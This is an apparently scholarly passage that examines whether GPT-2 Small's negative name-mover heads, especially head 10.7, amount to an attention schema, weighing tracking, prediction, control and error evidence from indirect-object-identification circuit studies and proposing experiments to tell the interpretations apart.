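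General assessments of transformers don't settle whether the negative heads have such a model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), summarizing Butlin and colleagues, says that machine attention is only a loose analogue of the attention in the theory and is not a self-model that could steer it. That assessment is about the attention mechanism itself. Chandaria and colleagues accept that transformers arguably have the kind of attention the theory needs, and say that a descriptive model of it is also required. Training could in principle produce such a model inside some head without anyone designing it, and a head that regularly opposes other heads is a reasonable place to look.

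### Tracking

At the final "to" of the Mary and John sentence, name mover 9.9 adds a weighted sum to the residual stream. Suppose its attention to each position $j$ changes by $d_j$, where the changes add up to zero because attention weights always sum to one. The head's output then changes by

$$\Delta h = \sum_j d_j\, W_{OV}\, x_j.$$

If $\Delta h$ is zero, the stream after layer 9 and every later query are unchanged, so no later component can respond to the difference. This is true of any transformer, whatever it has learned.

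These exact ties exist in long texts. A head in GPT-2 Small compresses what it reads into 64 numbers before writing, so $\Delta h = 0$ is a set of 64 equations, and requiring the changes to sum to zero adds one more. With more than 65 tokens, there are more unknowns than equations, and infinitely many attention patterns give the same output. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) therefore splits attention weights into a part that affects the output, called effective attention, and a part that doesn't. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) stresses that this is a practical problem for fairly long inputs.

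The Mary and John sentence has only about 15 tokens, so the counting argument doesn't apply to it. Even in long texts, exact ties may be rarer than that argument implies. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) counts an alternative pattern only if the head's own queries and keys could produce it. Each query in GPT-2 Small has only 64 numbers, so a head can't produce most conceivable patterns over a long text.

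Near-ties are easier to find, for instance in the sentences where Wang and colleagues mention the right name twice by inserting "Mary had a good day". If 9.9 moves a weight $d$ from the first "Mary" to the second, its output changes by

$$\Delta h = d\, W_{OV}\,(x_{\text{second}} - x_{\text{first}}).$$

Both vectors mainly encode the same name, so the difference should be small. It won't be zero, because the two mentions have different positions and different words before them.

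Suppose the head would write a vector of length 10 for either mention, and the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.98. The vectors differ by a length of 2, so moving half of the head's attention from one mention to the other changes the output by a length of 1. If the vectors for "Mary" and "John" have a similarity of 0.5, the same move between names changes the output by a length of 5. A later head could therefore detect a switch between names much more easily than a switch between two mentions of one name.

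One could object that this requirement is too strict, since an attention schema is a simplified model. A state that represented "9.9 is attending to Mary" might qualify even if it didn't distinguish the two mentions.

But by that looser standard, almost any response to the output would count. Wang and colleagues found a correlation above 0.81 between a head's attention to a name and how strongly its output pointed along that name's unembedding direction, so anything that tracks the output also tracks the attention. To find out which of the two a later head represents, we need cases where one is high and the other is low.

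An experiment by McDougall and colleagues comes close to testing whether the negative heads model the name movers' attention. They replaced what the negative heads receive from the name movers but left the name movers' own attention alone, so it stayed mostly on "Mary". The negative heads still lost nearly all of their preference for "Mary". This doesn't rule out a model of attention, because a model that gets its information from the name movers' output would have gone wrong in the same way.

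The experiment does make it unlikely that the negative heads use the S-inhibition signals, rather than the name movers' output, to infer where the name movers attended. Those signals were intact, but the preference for "Mary" still nearly vanished.

The name movers' output might contain the position they attended to, since some other heads' outputs contain positions. The S-inhibition heads' outputs encode where the repeated name first occurred, apparently as a distance from its second mention. When Wang and colleagues replaced these outputs with ones from sentences that had longer openings but the same distance between the two mentions, the logit difference only changed from 3.56 to 3.57.

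But the position a head's output encodes may not be the one the head attended to. The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", while their output encodes the position of the first. A later head that used this output to infer where they attended would identify the wrong "John".

The unexplained perpendicular component of the name movers' output leaves some doubt. McDougall and colleagues split 10.7's preference for "Mary" into fine-grained terms. In four of the ten largest, the perpendicular component matches a part of the key outside the token's effective embedding, and that part could hold information about position or context. But the largest terms involve the part of the key that identifies the token.

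So the negative heads don't meet the tracking condition on present evidence. They respond to which word the name movers have written, but nothing yet shows that they also track where it came from.

### Prediction

Heads 9.6 and 9.9 have already attended by the time head 10.7 runs, so there is nothing left to predict about their attention at that position. The model's output, however, is still to come. The residual stream at layer 10 holds a provisional next-word prediction, and 10.7 changes it before it becomes final.

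Name mover 10.0 is a less obvious case. It runs in parallel with 10.7, so 10.7 can't read its output, but both heads attend to "Mary". This can make 10.7 seem to anticipate 10.0.

Matching attention isn't enough to show that one head models another. In the list-sorting model from *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, an observer could infer much of the copying head's attention from the suppressing head's, although no information passes between them. In GPT-2 Small, heads 10.0 and 10.7 seem to use different information to attend to "Mary". Head 10.0 relies on the S-inhibition signals, and 10.7 relies mostly on the output of 9.6 and 9.9.

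Head 10.7 runs before the heads in layer 11, so it could in principle anticipate their attention. To do so, it would need to contain information about where a later head such as 11.10 would attend under different conditions, and its output would have to depend on that information. No published experiment appears to have tested for this. There is also little need for such prediction, since 11.10 already adjusts to whatever 10.7 has written.

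Head 10.7 also cannot directly affect how the name movers process the next word. Heads in layers 9 and 10 receive input only from earlier layers, at every position, so 10.7's output can reach them only through the text the model generates. If 10.7 suppresses "love" and the model outputs "war", the name movers' next queries are computed starting from "war". But every component that affects the choice of word has this kind of influence.

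The prediction condition therefore fails for the name movers, and for later heads there is no evidence that it holds.

### Control

Shiller and colleagues define an attention schema as a representation of how a system distributes its attention, "with the function of controlling it". Head 10.7 mainly changes logits rather than attention. About 86% of its measured benefit to the loss bypasses every later head.

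*Talking Heads* (2024), which studies how the S-inhibition heads communicate with name mover 9.9, describes these heads, in contrast to the negative heads, as blocking the movers' attention to certain tokens. Their influence is strong enough to reverse the answer. When Wang and colleagues reversed the position signal but not the name signal, the model preferred "John" by 0.99.

These heads clearly control attention, but there is no sign that they track it. They run before the name movers and mark a name for them to avoid. A controller with a model of attention might send a weaker signal when the name movers would not have attended to that name anyway, but nobody seems to have tested whether these heads do this.

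Information in this circuit flows only one way, from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers and then to the negative heads. The S-inhibition heads therefore steer the name movers without access to their output, and the negative heads read that output too late to change what the name movers do. Even if we treated the S-inhibition heads and negative heads as one system, it would lack the feedback that an attention schema needs to correct attention.

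The best evidence of control by a negative head is head 10.7's effect on head 11.10. Head 10.7 changes 11.10's real attention weights, and this seems to improve predictions.

Head 10.7 influences where head 11.10 attends by changing the prediction that 11.10 responds to. Any component that lowered the logit of "Mary" before layer 11 would have a similar effect. Head 10.7 therefore meets the control condition only in a weak, indirect sense.

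### Error

Head 10.7 often suppresses a word that turns out to be right. If the head had a model of attention, could that model have been wrong in these cases?

In the Mary and John sentence, the negative head's error can't come from misrepresenting what the name movers attend to. They attend to "Mary", at 0.59 on average, so a state representing them as attending to "Mary" would be accurate. The head still makes the right answer less likely. Its error is about the next word, and representing attention accurately wouldn't prevent it.

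A fixed rule of lowering the logits of copied words explains such errors better. Suppose the model gives a copied word a probability of 50%, and a head lowers its logit by 1, which reduces the probability to about 27%. If the word was right, the loss rises by 0.62. If it was wrong, the probabilities of all other words grow by the same factor and the loss falls by 0.38. Lowering the logit therefore reduces the average loss whenever the word is right less than 38% of the time. If it is right 30% of the time, the head makes the prediction worse in three cases out of ten but still lowers the average loss by 0.08.

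McDougall and colleagues found this pattern. The heads harmed almost as many completions as they helped, and the average benefit was small. A head can harm a completion without misrepresenting anything.

A negative head can still respond to a false signal. When McDougall and colleagues amplified head 9.9's output in a negative head's query, the negative head's attention score for "Mary" rose, although 9.9 was attending to the name no more than before. If the query represents 9.9's attention, the amplification made that representation inaccurate, and the negative head's response was inaccurate in the same way.

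The same description works if the query represents the model's prediction. The real residual stream predicted "Mary" no more strongly than before, so the query misrepresented the prediction too. The head's errors therefore fit a state that can be wrong about something, but they give no reason to think that the state is about attention. They also make the head suppress a word too much, whereas the error condition requires a matching mistake in how attention is controlled.

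### Three interpretations

The strongest argument that these heads model attention starts with the fact that they attend specifically to the name a name mover has copied. The perpendicular component also gives them information beyond the prediction, and it could mark the word as one that a particular head has copied from the text.

The theory's supporters could add that a model may be crude and still useful. Farrell and colleagues suggest that an attention schema may also model the attention of others, and a negative head that registered "another head is attending to Mary" would do this to a small degree. This is a fair argument that negative heads track attention, but it doesn't show that they predict or control it.

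Alternatively, the heads may have only a learned reaction to copying. Head 10.7's query matrix picks up traces of copying, and its output matrix subtracts the copied word. Training could have set both matrices this way because the combination lowered the loss, and the head would not need to represent another head's attention.

Some details fit this interpretation well. After removing all three name movers, Wang and colleagues found that head 10.7 slightly raised the logit difference. Since the head lowers the names it attends to, it was presumably lowering "John" more than "Mary", which makes sense if it reacts to whatever prediction is left. McDougall and colleagues, who replaced only the negative heads' input, instead found a slight preference for "Mary". In one of Stanford's retrained versions of GPT-2 Small, a head also lowered the correct name less after the name movers were ablated.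 That head normally attended about equally to the correct name and to the second mention of the other name, so its attention matched the name movers' poorly.

Behavior that looks purposeful in an ablation can have a mundane cause. Rushing and Nanda write that when they first found self-repair, they assumed that models were repairing themselves intentionally. They then discovered that part of the effect came from normalization.

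A middle view is that head 10.7 monitors the model's current prediction. On this view, the head carries information about the model's own state, but that state is a provisional answer, regardless of which component produced it. This fits iterative inference, in which each layer refines a guess held in the residual stream.

Rushing and Nanda's test for self-repressing heads could help answer this. They add a head's output to the residual stream that the head reads. In GPT-2 Medium, head 21.1 wrote less the more they added. If head 10.7 monitors predictions, adding its output to its input should weaken the prediction of "Mary" there and reduce the head's attention to her name.

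The difference between monitoring and reacting is small, and partly a matter of description. Saying that a head monitors predictions is the stronger empirical claim, because it implies that equally strong predictions should attract equal attention whatever their source. That can't be quite true of 10.7, because unembedding directions alone don't explain its attention and it seems to favor capitalized words. I suspect it mostly monitors predictions but has also learned some sensitivity to the particular ways GPT-2's heads copy names.

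### Experiments that could separate them

GPT-2 Small is still the best model for such tests. McDougall and colleagues found much weaker copy suppression in Llama-2 7B and 13B. They also found no clear division in those models between heads that promote the right name on the Mary and John task and heads that suppress it.

**Change the routing and keep the output.** Editing 9.9's attention weights and then restoring its exact output would be pointless, because nothing later in the model could change. A more informative version works through the causes of attention:

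1. Take sentences that mention "Mary" twice.
2. Alter the S-inhibition signals so that the name movers switch from one mention to the other.
3. Put the name movers' original outputs back, but leave the altered signals in the stream.
4. Measure whether 10.7's attention also switches.

If head 10.7 models the name movers' attention from its causes, its own attention should change as theirs does across many alterations, and should stay the same when an alteration doesn't affect theirs. On the other two views, 10.7's attention should change little or not at all. A positive result would need careful interpretation, because 10.7 might simply respond to the same signals as the name movers do.

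Skipping step 3 would also be worthwhile, because it would preserve the small difference between the two mentions. If head 10.7 consistently attended to the same mention as the name movers, that would be the first real sign of tracking.

One test would be to insert a prediction that no head copied. An experimenter could choose a word in the text that the copying heads largely ignore, such as "store", and add its unembedding direction to the residual stream that head 10.7 uses for its query. They could then compare 10.7's response with its response to a word that head 9.9 has copied, with both words at the same logit. The closest existing experiment amplified the unembedding direction of "Mary", which the name movers were already copying.

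A more natural version would use a question the model can answer from memory, with the answer also appearing earlier in the text. If every earlier head were blocked from attending to that appearance, the prediction would come from memory. A prediction monitor should still suppress the answer as usual, but a head that models copying, or one that reacts to traces only copying leaves, should respond much less.

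One way to look for routing information in 10.7's query is to train a simple decoder to estimate from it how much 9.9 attended to each mention of "Mary". The decoder must beat one that has only the name movers' outputs. Without that comparison, its accuracy would be misleading, since a correlation of 0.81 means that the output already accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in attention to a name.

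Even a successful decoder would show only that the information is present. The next step would be to remove the decoded direction from the query and check whether head 10.7 attends differently.

| Experiment | Model of attention | Learned reaction | Prediction monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers switch mentions, output restored | 10.7's attention follows | Little or no change | Little or no change |
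| Predicted word that no head copied | Weak response | Weaker response without the usual traces of copying | Same response as to a copied word |
| Routing in the query, beyond the output | Present, and removing it changes attention | Absent or unused | Absent or unused |

**A useful control is to repeat every experiment with the normalization factor frozen.** Adding a signal to the stream usually makes the stream longer, so layer normalization shrinks everything else that the head reads. A perpendicular signal 30% as long as the stream lengthens it by about 4%, enough to distort a comparison between two inserted signals. None of the three views attributes 10.7's attention to this rescaling, so under all three, freezing the factor should not change the results. Any difference that disappeared would be an artifact. McDougall and colleagues' amplification result survived this check, which is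 encouraging for the insertion experiment.

These experiments mostly concern tracking. If one of them found a state that represents routing, the test of control would be to alter that state and measure attention in layer 11, the only layer where 10.7 can still affect attention before the model predicts the next word.
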